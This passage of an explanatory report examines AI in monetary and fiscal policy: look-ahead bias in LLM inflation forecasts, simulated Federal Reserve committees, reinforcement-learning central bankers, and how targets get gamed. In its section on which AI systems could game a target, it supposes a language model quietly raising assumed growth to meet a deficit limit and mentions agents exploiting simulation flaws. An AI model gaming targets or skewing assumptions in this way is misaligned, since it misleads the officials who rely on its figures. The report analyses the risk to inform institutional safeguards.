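The remaining option is to test models on events after their training cutoff. *Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out the conditions for a valid test, argues that economists can manage leakage by choosing the model and research design carefully. But they may not know the exact cutoff. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave October 2023 for GPT-4o, while economists in France gave June 2024. Both dates may be right, since OpenAI has released several versions of the model, but the choice of date determines whether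 three calendar quarters of data count as unseen. Unseen data are also scarce, because each new model has a later cutoff and the count of unseen quarters starts again from zero.

### The Czech trial and other forecasting tests

In February 2025, the Czech National Bank published its first trial of language models on past data. The trial used OpenAI's o1 and xAI's Grok 2, both from 2024. For each quarter from 2019, staff told the models to assume that they were at that date "with no access to any later information" and to forecast Czech inflation a year ahead. The table shows the root mean square error in percentage points, which gives extra weight to large misses.

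| Period of the outcomes | o1 | Grok 2 | Market analysts | Bank's core model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable inflation, 2020 Q1 to 2021 Q1 | 1.09 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| High inflation, 2021 Q2 to 2023 Q1 | 7.94 | 9.05 | 9.99 | 8.41 |
| Return to target, 2023 Q2 to 2024 Q3 | 1.81 | 3.45 | 2.31 | 0.50 |
| All 19 quarters | 5.28 | 6.19 | 6.63 | 5.48 |

o1 ranked first overall, and the bank suggested that it could serve as an indicator of future rises in inflation. But the ranking depends on the eight quarters of high inflation, which account for about 95 per cent of o1's total squared error. In the other eleven quarters, the core model's error was less than half of o1's.

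Those eight quarters are also the ones where memory would help most. o1 did not recite the outcomes, since it missed by about 8 points, but even a slight influence from memory could account for its lead over the core model. If o1 had forecast as well as the core model and then put a weight of 6 per cent on the remembered outcome, its error would have fallen from 8.41 to 7.91, slightly better than its actual score. The trial cannot show whether this happened. The bank warned that the models' reliability is limited outside their training data, and concluded that they suit a supporting role.

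*ChatMacro*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan, 2026), comes closer to isolating the effect. The researchers collected ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation in real time and also had it produce backdated ones. The backdated forecasts were about as accurate as standard benchmarks, but the real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and hardly changed when new inflation figures came out. The result shows how badly a test on past data can mislead, though it doesn't indicate how accurate current models are, because the model tested was GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023.

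Not every study has found leakage. In *LLMs vs. econometric models for nowcasting GDP growth*, André, Bessec and Goulby (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), to estimate French GDP growth in past quarters. The Banque de France's nowcasting models were more accurate in normal times, but the language models were more accurate once the pandemic was included. The economists saw no sign of hindsight in the answers for the period around the start of the pandemic. The answers were also closer to the first published GDP figures than to the revised ones, and the economists took this as further evidence against leakage.

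That second check is weaker than it looks because newspapers report the first figure much more widely than the revisions, so a model that had memorised the news would show the same pattern. The researchers also gave the models no data, to imitate an analyst who simply asks a chatbot. A model's only information about a quarter in 2015 therefore came from its training text, which mixes articles from before and after the GDP release.

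Economists at Colombia's central bank avoid the problem by testing models on the future. In *Experimenting with Large Language Models for Inflation Forecasting in Colombia*, Garavito-Acosta, Martinez-Rivera and colleagues (2026) ask GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, 2025) every day to forecast inflation for the next 24 months. They compare six set-ups, starting with little more than past data and adding other indicators, guidance from economic theory and finally web search. With more information, the forecasts were less smooth and stayed above the bank's 3 per cent target throughout. This is plausible, since inflation was 6.1 per cent in June 2026. The forecasts also broadly match expectations reported in surveys, but this is weak evidence of their quality because a model with web search can find other people's forecasts.

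The Colombian economists have not yet measured accuracy because too few outcomes are known. A 24-month forecast made in August 2026 cannot be checked until August 2028, when GPT-4o will be four years old. The bank will then have a clean test of the model, but will probably no longer want to use it.

Developers adapt time-series language models to continue sequences of numbers instead of sentences. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar compared several of these models with standard forecasting methods on a large database of US indicators. According to Garavito-Acosta and colleagues, performance varied from model to model. These models can also have look-ahead bias if their training data included the series used to test them.

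Most of these results come from models from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones have improved. In a test by Giannellis and colleagues, which the Colombian economists also describe, GPT-5 (August 2025) and two older models generally beat simple statistical methods at forecasting US and euro area inflation one month ahead. But that test also used past data, and the task was easy because annual inflation combines twelve monthly price changes, eleven of which are already known.

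Better evidence on newer models has to come from forecasts of figures that nobody knows yet. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) collects language models' estimates of economic indicators before the official release. These estimates, called nowcasts, suit this method because the official figures are published within weeks, while the model is still in use. But a good nowcast doesn't guarantee a good inflation forecast two years ahead.

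### Simulated Federal Reserve committees

Some researchers use language models to simulate the Federal Open Market Committee rather than its staff. The committee has twelve voting members and sets US interest rates at eight scheduled meetings a year. Several copies of a language model play members with different outlooks, read the economic data, debate and vote. The researchers then compare the result with the committee's real decision.

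Two such simulations had very different scores. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reported getting 93.75 per cent of decisions right for 2023 and 2024. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs* (Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa, 2025) reported an F1 score of 0.48 on 60 meetings from 2000 to 2025. The first used GPT-4o and the second used the smaller GPT-4o-mini, both OpenAI models from 2024.

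F1 is a different measure from accuracy. It combines precision, the share of a model's predictions of an outcome that were right, with recall, which here means the share of actual cases that the model caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The results of Takano and colleagues show how it works:

| Actual decision | Predicted raise | Predicted hold | Predicted cut |
|---|---|---|---|
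| Raise (15 meetings) | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Hold (30 meetings) | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| Cut (15 meetings) | 0 | 11 | 4 |

The simulated committee predicted six cuts and was right about four, a precision of 0.67. There were fifteen real cuts, so its recall was 0.27. These give an F1 of 0.38 for cuts. The same calculation gives 0.47 for raises and 0.58 for holds, and the average of the three is 0.48. The committee got 31 of 60 meetings right, an accuracy of 52 per cent. Always predicting a hold would have been 50 per cent accurate, but its average F1 would have been 0.22 because it would have missed every raise and every cut.

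The two simulations' results differ by about 40 points even on the same measure, and the choice of meetings probably explains much of the gap. Central banks tend to repeat their decisions, raising rates at several meetings in a row and then pausing for months. Hou and colleagues used all 16 scheduled meetings in their two years, and a rule that repeats the direction of the previous decision would have been right at 12 of them, or 75 per cent. Takano and colleagues considered repeated decisions too easy and excluded every meeting whose decision matched the one before or after it, so the same rule would score zero on their sample.

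The simulated committees also had different information. Takano's committee received the Beige Book (the Federal Reserve's survey of regional business conditions), recent inflation and unemployment figures, and the last two decisions, and it voted about two weeks before each meeting. Hou's committee received data up to two days before each meeting, including the real committee members' interest-rate projections and the probability of each outcome implied by market prices. By then, market prices usually predict the decision correctly. Hou and colleagues did not report how often the outcome that markets rated most likely was correct, which is the comparison that would show whether the simulated debate added anything. One of their benchmarks, a linear regression, predicted the direction correctly at 31 per cent of meetings, while always predicting a hold would have been correct at 56 per cent.

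The sample is also small, at 16 meetings. The best of three versions of the system got 15 of them right, an accuracy of 93.75 per cent, and the other two got 14.

Memory may also have raised the score. Between 6 and 12 of the 16 meetings took place before GPT-4o's training data ended, depending on which cutoff date is right. Hou and colleagues argue that their agents reason from the documents they were given, since agents with those documents do better than a model relying on its training alone. But the documents could improve the score by informing the debate, revealing the market's forecast or helping the model recall the period. Memory alone doesn't ensure a high score, however. Takano and colleagues told their model the month of each meeting, and most of the decisions were probably in its training data, but the model still got nearly half of them wrong.

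Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, used GPT-4o-mini to imitate 17 Federal Reserve officials. For each date, they gave each imitation only the speeches, testimony and other remarks that its official had already made in public. They turned the answers into an index, which predicted decisions from 2022 to 2025 with 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 47 per cent for always choosing the most common outcome. Repeating the last direction would have been more accurate, at 78 per cent (25 of the 32 scheduled meetings). The index may still be useful for anticipating changes in direction, because it moved roughly nine months before the interest rate did, and repeating the last direction cannot predict a change. Limiting the statements to earlier dates does not remove what GPT-4o-mini learned in training, which may include some of the decisions being predicted.

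### Does predicting the vote show good judgment?

These scores are arguably evidence of judgment, because the real committee consists of experts with a large staff, and a system that votes as they do must respond sensibly to inflation and unemployment. Takano's simulated committee never predicted a rate increase when the real one cut rates, or a cut when it raised them. An assistant that can predict how a committee usually reacts could also help the committee's staff prepare for members' questions.

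The tests count a prediction as correct if it matches the committee's vote, whether or not that vote served the mandate. In September 2021, US consumer prices were 5.4 per cent higher than a year earlier, and the Federal Reserve kept its interest rate near zero. It did not raise the rate until March 2022, and many economists now think it waited too long. A simulated committee that voted to raise the rate in September 2021 would have been marked wrong, even though that may have been the better decision. A system trained on enough past votes would learn the committee's reaction function, including its mistakes.

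A simulation by Kazinnik (2026) shows how far the goals of predicting officials' decisions and advising them well can diverge. It compared a committee of language models under political pressure with a rational baseline. The average interest rate was almost the same, 4.38 per cent against 4.39, but the language models' committee had dissenting votes in 88 per cent of meetings, compared with 61 per cent for the baseline. If real officials respond to pressure, a system must reproduce that response to predict them well, but the same response would be a defect in an adviser, since governments gave central banks independence largely to keep such pressure out of interest-rate decisions.

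To test an AI system's policy judgment, researchers would have to score its recommendations by their effect on inflation and employment. They cannot observe what would have happened at a different interest rate, so they would have to estimate it with a structural model, and the score's accuracy would depend on that model. Predicting a committee's votes is a popular test partly because it avoids this problem. A high score on that test supports using the system to forecast the committee's decisions, but it is little reason to let the system advise the committee.

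Language models can also be used to assess whether monetary policy is tight or loose. *Assessing Monetary Policy Globally* (Vilán, 2026), a Federal Reserve note published in October, uses both language models and semi-structural models to assess monetary policy across countries. A semi-structural model combines a few economic relationships with statistical estimates of long-run trends. *One Policy Rate, Many Stances* (González-Astudillo and Vilán, 2025) used one to estimate a neutral interest rate for each of 19 euro area countries. It added each country's inflation trend to its natural rate, which is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that would neither stimulate nor slow the economy. If the natural rate is 0.5 per cent and the inflation trend is 2 per cent, the neutral rate is 2.5 per cent, and a policy rate of 3 per cent is slightly tight.

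No statistical office publishes the true neutral rate, so researchers cannot check a language model's estimate of it against an outcome. They can only see whether it agrees with the estimate from a semi-structural model, and it may agree because the language model's training text contained central banks' published estimates. When the two disagree, economists can trace the semi-structural estimate back to a particular trend or assumption and argue about it, but they have no equally reliable way to do that with the language model's estimate.

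## How an AI system could misread or game an inflation target or a fiscal rule

An AI system that forecasts well can still give bad advice if it works towards the wrong goal. It misreads a mandate when it pursues a wrong version of the goal, for instance by ignoring employment when the law makes it part of the mandate. It games a mandate when it meets the target but defeats its purpose, for instance by advising a finance ministry to freeze a few prices in the index while the rest keep rising. Officials can correct a misreading by stating the goal more precisely, but this does not stop gaming and may encourage it by making clear exactly which number the system has to meet.

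Even without bad intent, a program that ranks policies by a formula can both misread and game an inflation target or a fiscal rule if the formula leaves out something the government cares about.

### What the mandates leave open

The ECB, the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England all aim for 2 per cent inflation, but their published goals leave much else to judgment. The table compares the ECB's strategy statement (2025), the Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026) and the British remit, in which the chancellor sets the Bank's goals at least once a year. The British wording comes from Reeves's *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee* (2024). The present chancellor, John Healey, kept the target in October 2026 and continued to allow temporary deviations from it, according to Financial News' *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC* (2026).

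| Question | ECB | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon must inflation return to 2 per cent? | "over the medium term" | "potentially different time horizons" for jobs and prices | The committee judges the horizon |
| Is inflation below target as bad as inflation above it? | "equally undesirable" | No explicit answer | The target is "symmetric" |
| How much do jobs and output count? | Only "without prejudice" to price stability | "a balanced approach" | "subject to" price stability |
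| What should happen after a supply shock? | The response is "context-specific" | It depends on "the extent of departures" from both goals | Inflation may deviate "temporarily" |

None of the texts gives a length for the medium term, so two systems could make different recommendations that both fit the ECB's wording. If an energy shock raises inflation for two years and then fades, a system that aims for 2 per cent inflation in two years would recommend a large rise in interest rates, while one that aims for it in three years might recommend none.

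The employment goal is even harder to express as a formula. The Federal Reserve describes the maximum level of employment as "not directly measurable" and accepts that employment may run above its estimates of that level without necessarily endangering price stability. The usual loss function contradicts this because it squares the output gap, and so penalises output 2 per cent above the sustainable level as heavily as output 2 per cent below it.

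A system could also mistake a reporting rule for a goal. The governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the chancellor whenever inflation is more than 1 percentage point from the target. Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026) reports that the economist Charlie Bean estimated in 1998 that inflation might be that far off 40 to 60 per cent of the time, yet the first letter came only after ten years. A model that learned from those years could easily conclude that the committee was defending a range, although Reeves specified that the thresholds "do not define a target range".

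Even the choice of price index can lead to error. The ECB believes its official index would represent households better if it included the costs of owning a home, and it also checks measures that include them. A system that aims only at the official index would ignore those measures.

Central bankers defend much of this vagueness. In *Remaining anchored*, Bailey (2026) called the lack of a specified weight on output "a feature not a bug", because the right response to a shock depends on what caused it and cannot be set in advance.

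### One supply shock, four weights

A program still needs a number for the weight on output, and its advice can depend heavily on that number. Suppose that energy prices jump and that

inflation = 2 + 0.3x + 3

where x is the output gap in per cent and the final 3 is the supply shock. Each point by which higher interest rates push output below its sustainable level lowers inflation by 0.3 points. The adviser chooses x to minimise

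loss = (inflation − 2)² + λx²

Central banks normally add up such losses over many future quarters, but one period is enough here. Substituting the first formula into the second gives (3 + 0.3x)² + λx², which is smallest at

x = −0.9 / (0.09 + λ)

The last column of the table scores each result as a committee with a weight of 0.25 would.

| Weight the system uses (λ) | Output gap (per cent) | Inflation (per cent) | Loss at λ = 0.25 |
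|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.0 | 2.0 | 25.0 |
| 0.1 | −4.7 | 3.6 | 8.1 |
| 0.25 | −2.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| 1 | −0.8 | 4.8 | 7.7 |

A system that puts a weight of zero on output hits the inflation target exactly and causes a slump. By the committee's standard, this is far worse than keeping output at its sustainable level and letting inflation reach 5 per cent, which would score 9. Such advice would alarm any committee, so it would probably do little harm. A weight of 0.1 is more dangerous because its result looks reasonable. The committee would give up an extra 2 per cent of output to lower inflation by 0.6 points, and might not notice that a programmer had made that choice.

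The mandate does not determine the weight. In *The MPC's remit and trade-off management*, Harrison and Waldron (2026) of the Bank of England read the remit as implying a weight above zero and perhaps below 1. They also cite a 2017 speech in which Mark Carney, then governor, judged a weight of 0.25 broadly consistent with the committee's past behaviour. For weights from 0 to 1, the best output gap in the example ranges from −10 to −0.8 per cent.

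A weight of 0.25 on output would not be right every time either. Bailey argued for a high weight when higher petrol and utility prices raise inflation directly, because higher interest rates would take effect only after that rise had passed. He favoured a moderate weight once energy costs feed into other prices, and a low one for second-round effects. An energy shock can cause all three effects at once, in unknown proportions. An AI system that never changed the weight would therefore misread the remit, even if its weight was right on average.

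The timing of the change is also a matter of judgment. In May 2026 Bailey defended holding Bank Rate at 3.75 per cent and said that tolerance of above-target inflation would weaken if signs of second-round effects emerged. The committee raised the rate in November, when evidence of such effects was still limited. A system could not have worked out that date from the remit, which contains no rule for it.

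A system may not be able to learn the weight from past decisions, because many of them carry no information about it. Without the supply shock, the example becomes inflation = 2 + 0.3x, and an output gap of zero gives a loss of zero whatever λ is, so committees with very different weights would behave identically. Harrison and Waldron found that shocks forcing a choice between inflation and output were relatively rare in Britain from 1993 to 2007 and became much more common afterwards. A system trained on decisions from that earlier period could reproduce nearly all of them and still have the weight badly wrong.

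Officials can run a simple check. In this model, every recommended outcome implies a weight:

λ = −0.3 × (inflation − 2) / x

If a system recommends a policy that leads to inflation of 3.5 per cent and an output gap of −5 per cent, it has in effect used a weight of 0.09. A committee that considers 0.25 about right can then object to that weight. However, the 0.09 is only as reliable as the estimated 0.3, and a system that writes its advice in prose may imply different weights on different days.

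### What economists learned from writing contracts for central bankers

Governments faced a similar problem when they handed interest rates to central bankers. In *Getting the right directions* (2026), Alan Taylor, a member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, described mandates as "devices that align a specialised institution" with what society cares about. Economists had studied how to achieve this alignment since the 1980s, starting with the temptation to let inflation run a little high to gain some output. People come to expect the higher inflation, so prices rise faster without any gain in output.

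In the standard model, the government aims for output k per cent above the sustainable level. With the slope from the example, average inflation then exceeds the target by

excess = λk / 0.3

At λ = 0.25 and k = 1, the excess is 0.83 points.

In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does, and so puts a smaller weight, λ, on output. In the example, a λ of 0.1 cuts excess inflation to 0.33 percentage points, but the banker overreacts to supply shocks and lets output fall by 4.7 per cent instead of 2.6. Rogoff therefore concluded that the banker's weight on output should be lower than society's but above zero.

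Carl Walsh suggested in 1995 that the government could appoint a central banker who weighs inflation against output as society does, and reduce the banker's pay by a fixed amount for each point of inflation. In the model, the temptation to inflate is equally strong whatever shock hits the economy, so a constant penalty can cancel it exactly without changing how the banker responds to shocks.

Both proposals assume the policymaker optimises a formula, which describes a reinforcement learning system better than a person. A human governor also has a reputation, colleagues and some sense of what parliament would tolerate. Bailey describes the remit as an "incomplete contract" between the government and the committee, as do Harrison and Waldron. The governor's open letter has to explain the trade-off the committee made, and the chancellor can reply that the balance is wrong. A fixed λ in a computer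 program would fill the gap in that contract, possibly with a number that neither the chancellor nor the committee would have chosen.

Walsh's contract also depends on a price index that measures inflation accurately. If the central banker could lower measured inflation without slowing the general rise in prices, the contract would give them a reason to do so, and a larger penalty would strengthen that incentive.

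### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to fail once it is used for control. The classic example comes from British monetary policy. In 1971 the authorities removed ceilings on bank lending and planned to control money growth through interest rates, relying on a relation between money, incomes and interest rates that economists had estimated from earlier data. Banks, now free to compete, began to bid for deposits by offering higher rates, and the money supply grew much faster than the old relation implied. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, made the observation in a 1975 paper for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia.

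From the end of 1973, the Bank of England tried to limit money growth by penalising banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, under a scheme nicknamed the corset. Banks responded by guaranteeing companies' short-term bills, which investors then bought. This gave companies credit without increasing the deposits that the Bank counted. When the Bank abolished the corset in 1980, much of this business returned to the banks' books and the measured money supply jumped.

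A relation can break down because the public changes its behaviour, as the Lucas critique describes, or because whoever has to meet a target finds a way to manipulate the number directly. The second is gaming, and it is what banks did under the corset.

### Ways to game an inflation target

A government can lower measured inflation by acting on the prices it controls. Rachel Reeves's letter to Governor Bailey, *CPI inflation* (HM Treasury, 2025), lists several such measures. The budget took about £150 off the average household's energy bills, froze regulated rail fares and prescription charges for a year, and extended a cut in fuel duty. Together the measures would lower inflation by 0.5 percentage points in the second quarter of 2026. Reeves called this the largest near-term reduction from government policy that the Office for Budget Responsibility had forecast at any single fiscal event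 outside a crisis.

A subsidy lowers annual inflation only temporarily. Suppose a price index would rise by 3 per cent a year, from 100 to 103 and then to 106.1, but a one-year subsidy holds it at 102.5 in the first year. Measured inflation falls to 2.5 per cent that year, then rises to 3.5 per cent when the subsidy ends and the index goes from 102.5 to 106.1. A permanent subsidy avoids the rebound, but inflation still returns to 3 per cent. Tax and administered price changes can also push inflation up, as they did in early 2025. Taylor (2026), in *Report to the Treasury Select Committee*, called the result a "temporary hump".

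The British measures are poor evidence of gaming, because Reeves announced them openly and presented them as help with living costs. The Bank of England also said in February 2026 that energy prices, "including from Budget 2025", explained much of the expected fall in inflation. But an AI adviser told by a ministry to bring inflation below 3 per cent would find that such measures could lower it by half a point faster than any change in interest rates. Whether recommending them amounted to gaming would depend on whether the ministry wanted cheaper energy for households or only a lower inflation figure.

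The easier way for an AI system inside a central bank to game an inflation target is through the forecast. Suppose that inflation is 3 points above a 2 per cent target and that, if interest rates stay unchanged, a fixed share of the excess carries over each year. If half carries over, the excess after two years is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 points, so the forecast is 2.75 per cent. The forecast would be 3.5 per cent with a 70 per cent share and 2.3 per cent with a 30 per cent share. After an unusual shock, staff may be unable to rule out any of these shares. A system that scores better when its forecast returns to target would favour the 30 per cent share, and the committee would see less need to raise rates.

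Later outcomes expose such choices slowly, because a pattern in two-year forecasts takes many years to establish. The Bank of England published its first *Forecast Evaluation Report* in January 2026, according to Financial News. Regular reports of this kind would show whether forecasts return to 2 per cent more often than inflation does.

### How governments have gamed fiscal rules

There are more ways to game a fiscal rule because the government that must obey it also writes the budget. In the invented country, the tax cut left a deficit of 31 billion, or 3.1 per cent of output, against a limit of 3 per cent. The government needs to find 1 billion, and officials could meet the rule on paper without making the public finances any sounder. They could assume that the tax cut recovers 3 billion of revenue through changes in behaviour instead of 2 billion. They could raise the growth forecast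 slightly. They could move 1 billion of spending into next year, then postpone it again. Or they could give a state railway the 1 billion it needs and record the payment as a purchase of shares, which does not count towards the deficit if the accountants accept it as an investment.

*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries and found that the forecasts were too favourable on average. The table gives the average size of this bias.

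| Years ahead | Budget balance (per cent of GDP) | Economic growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Frankel also estimated that each point of growth below the forecast worsened the budget balance by about half a per cent of GDP. By that estimate, the three-year error in the growth forecast accounts for about 0.9 points of the 1.5-point error in the budget forecast. By the same estimate, raising the invented country's growth forecast by only 0.2 points would supply the missing billion.

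Forecasts can be too optimistic without any gaming. Officials may honestly expect a boom to last, and spending may overrun after they have made a fair forecast. Frankel also raised the possibility that budget officials deliberately set ambitious targets to get the best result they can. The 2008 financial crisis may explain some of the optimism too, because most of the data come from around 1999 to 2011, and almost any forecast made shortly before the crisis would look optimistic afterwards.

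The stronger sign of gaming is that the bias was worse among euro countries subject to the Stability and Growth Pact, the EU agreement that enforces the 3 per cent deficit limit. The crisis also hit countries outside the pact, so it cannot easily explain the difference. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, a follow-up to Frankel's research, reports that most euro countries with deficits above 3 per cent kept forecasting a return below the limit every year until the crisis of 2010. Forecasts can be too optimistic without such a rule, however. The United States, which is outside the pact, overestimated its budget balance by around 3 per cent of GDP when forecasting three years ahead. In 2001 the White House predicted surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years, but the outlook soon changed to a deficit of about the same size.

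Creative accounting leaves a different trace. Government debt should grow each year by the amount of the deficit. Any difference is called a stock-flow adjustment:

change in debt = deficit + stock-flow adjustment

If a government reports a deficit of 30 billion and its debt rises by 36 billion, the 6 billion difference is called the stock-flow adjustment. Some adjustments have harmless causes, such as a fall in the currency that raises the value of foreign-currency debt. Others come from payments, such as one to a railway, that the government borrows to make but leaves out of the deficit.

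Von Hagen and Wolff's *What do deficits tell us about debt?* (2006) found that the pact's rules had led EU governments to use stock-flow adjustments to hide deficits. An earlier version, *What Do Deficits Tell Us About Debts?* (2004), reported that governments did this most with the part of the deficit caused by the business cycle. Real deficit cuts are especially painful in a recession, so accounting tricks are more useful then. James Alt, David Lassen and Joachim Wehner reached a similar conclusion in 2014 and linked the practice to elections and to budgets that outsiders find hard to follow. These studies detect a pattern across many budgets but cannot show that a particular railway payment was a trick.

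Chile offers some evidence that institutions can limit the problem. Since 2000 it has used independent expert panels to estimate the long-run trends that determine how much of a deficit counts as cyclical. Frankel found no optimistic bias in its official forecasts, even in booms, and its one-year growth forecasts were on average 0.8 percentage points too low. This evidence is limited because it comes from one country, which exports copper and may have had a run of good prices. Still, the panels keep the finance ministry from setting the assumptions it would be most tempted to skew in its own favor.

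### Which AI systems could game a target

This human record does not apply to every AI system. The ECB's forest model for inflation cannot game a mandate, because it is trained to match the inflation that actually occurred and controls no interest rate, tax or price. Moving a forecast towards the 2 per cent target would make it less accurate. A published forecast can influence wages and prices, but the model's training does not reward it for that. The model can still be badly wrong, as the Czech forest model was during the inflation surge.

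An AI system can game a target only if it is optimising for that target and can influence the outcome or the way officials measure it. A reinforcement learning system that sets interest rates in a simulated economy meets both conditions, and researchers have seen AI agents exploit flaws in such simulations. A language model meets them when a budget official asks it to adjust a plan until the deficit falls below 3 per cent and lets it edit the assumptions. If the official has not said which assumptions are off limits, the model could, without being told to cheat, raise the assumed growth rate by 0.2 points and write a fluent paragraph in support.

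Unlike governments, an AI system does not stand for election or fear a rebuke from Brussels. The findings of Frankel and of von Hagen and Wolff are therefore weak evidence that an AI system would game a fiscal rule unprompted. They are much better evidence of how the institutions using the system would behave, because those institutions would still have reasons to prefer a convenient number when software does the calculation.

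AI would also make convenient numbers easier to find. An official who might test five sets of assumptions in an afternoon could use a program to test thousands and keep those that looked most respectable. An independent budget office could rerun the government's plan under standard assumptions just as quickly. Which side gains more depends partly on whether the government has to publish its assumptions and model.

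Staff can game a target even with unbiased models, by choosing the one with the most favourable forecast. Suppose that a country is heading for a deficit of 3.2 per cent of output and that a ministry has 20 forecasting models, whose forecasts vary independently around 3.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The lowest of the 20 forecasts will on average be about 2.6 per cent. With five models, it would be about 2.85. In both cases the ministry can present a plan that complies with a 3 per cent limit, based on a model that has passed every test for bias. Real models share data and methods, so their forecasts would usually be closer together, and choosing the lowest would lower the projected deficit by less.

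Each model in this example optimises only for accuracy. The staff supply the target and influence the outcome by choosing which forecast to publish, perhaps without noticing. An economist has more reason to look for faults in a model when its forecast is inconvenient than when it is welcome. If the office repairs or retires the inconvenient models year after year, the models still in use will tend to produce the forecasts officials want.

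An audit of the chosen model would miss this, because the fault lies in how the ministry chose it. An outsider would need to see the forecasts that the ministry rejected. The ministry could also commit to one model, or to the average of all 20, before anyone has seen the results. The average would have shown 3.2 per cent. Following the example of Chile's panels, people outside the ministry could make that decision, but they would also have to control later changes to the model. Otherwise, the ministry could adjust the model after seeing the forecast to get the number it wants.

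## Experiments with AI policymakers in simulated economies

Researchers have put AI systems in charge of interest rates or taxes in simulated economies to see how the systems pursue a policy goal. Mistakes in a simulation don't put anyone out of work, so researchers can repeat the experiment thousands of times.

The model economy is a set of equations, or a population of simulated people, that turns this quarter's conditions and policy into next quarter's conditions. The AI, called the agent, observes some of those conditions and sets the interest rate or the tax schedule. It then receives a reward, usually the negative of the loss function.

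Raising interest rates can reduce output before it reduces inflation, so the reward may fall at first even if the decision was right. Many systems therefore also learn to estimate the sum of all later rewards and use it to evaluate each choice.

### A central banker trained on US data

*Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning* (Hinterlang and Tänzer, 2021) trained an agent on a small model of the US economy. The model has one equation for inflation and one for the output gap, both estimated from 80 quarters of data from 1987 to 2007. The paper estimated them first as linear equations and then as small neural networks, which can represent effects that change with the state of the economy. The neural networks fitted the data better.

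The agent observed inflation and the output gap, and in some versions their values from the previous quarter, but not the economy's equations. It then chose an interest rate of zero or more. The reward penalized squared deviations of inflation and output from their targets equally (λ = 1). Hinterlang and Tänzer noted that weighting inflation and unemployment equally, which is closer to the Federal Reserve's mandate, would put only a quarter as much weight on the output gap. They kept the higher weight because other economists had found that it improved welfare in a structural model.

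They then replayed the whole period with the same shocks but a different rule setting the interest rate. The table shows the average loss, which is half the squared difference between inflation and its target plus half the squared output gap. The balanced-approach rule is a Taylor rule that responds twice as strongly to the output gap.

| Policy | Linear economy | Neural-network economy |
|---|---|---|
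| Actual Federal Reserve policy | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Taylor rule | 1.96 | 7.36 |
| Balanced-approach rule | 2.21 | 1.29 |
| Best learned linear rule | 1.80 | 1.18 |
| Best learned nonlinear rule | Not trained | 1.04 |

In the neural-network economy, the best learned rule cut the loss by 45.5 per cent compared with actual policy, but the best improvement in the linear economy was 6 per cent.

The neural-network economy also behaves oddly when output is below its sustainable level. A higher interest rate then raises inflation, and inflation falls as output recovers. Hinterlang and Tänzer suggest that the 1990s may explain the second pattern, because the US output gap closed then while cheaper computers helped lower inflation. A neural network trained on those years can reproduce this coincidence as if it were a general economic relationship.

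This is why the Taylor rule performs so badly there. In a slump with inflation above target, the rule keeps the interest rate fairly high, which pushes inflation up further and deepens the slump. The learned rules avoid this because they were trained in that economy. The best linear one raises the interest rate by 1.35 points for each point of inflation, compared with 1.5 for the Taylor rule, and responds more to output. If high interest rates do reduce inflation in a slump, as most economists believe, the learned rules would lose some of their advantage.

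More strangely, when inflation is above target, the best nonlinear rule sets a lower interest rate if output is above its sustainable level than if output is at that level. The researchers suspect that the agent's training may never have included such combinations of high inflation and high output. If so, a committee would get the rule's least reliable advice when the economy is overheating.

Hinterlang and Tänzer also tested the linear rules in 11 structural models that had not been used in training. The rule that had scored 1.18 did worse than the Taylor rule, with the variance of inflation and output about 11 per cent higher on average. Another learned rule, which also used the previous quarter's values, had scored slightly worse in the economy used for training, at 1.24, but did 19 per cent better than the Taylor rule in the 11 models. They did not test the nonlinear rules, which had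 the best scores of all, because doing so would have required more complicated versions of the models.

More sophisticated agents do not always perform better. *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (Wang, 2025) compared nine learning methods in a linear model of the US economy. One of the simplest performed best. It fills in a table with the estimated value of each interest-rate change in each state of the economy. Its average score was −615 ± 310, so chance may have influenced the ranking.

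Giving an agent more instruments can also turn a political question into a technical one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an experiment by Khundadze and Semmler on a euro area divided into north and south. Their agent stabilised the economy about as well as a conventional optimiser, or better, and its learned policy included transfers of money between the two regions. These transfers are just another instrument in the model, but in Europe they need the agreement of governments that have argued about them for years.

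### A household that finds the best choice and then loses it

In the experiments so far, fixed equations represent the public. *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model* (Chen, Cont and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2021) instead models a household that learns, while the central bank and the tax authority follow fixed rules. Each quarter the household chooses how much to spend, save and work, then observes only the resulting utility (wellbeing, in the model's units). Economists can solve this model exactly, so the researchers could check whether the household found the best choices.

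The household reached the known solution after about 750,000 simulated quarters and then drifted away. It had no way to detect that its choices could not be improved, so it kept adjusting them, and in a longer run they moved around the solution in long cycles. The researchers stopped the drift by freezing the choices once they came within 0.01 per cent of the solution. They also had to cut the size of each adjustment to a ten-thousandth of the software's default to get the household to settle at all.

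Taken literally, 750,000 quarters is nearly 190,000 years, although Chen and colleagues point out that people who learn from one another would need far less time. The freezing is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to train a central-bank agent this way, because it requires knowing the answer in advance, and nobody knows the best interest-rate policy for a real economy. If the agent drifted in the same way, its advice would depend partly on when its developers stopped training it.

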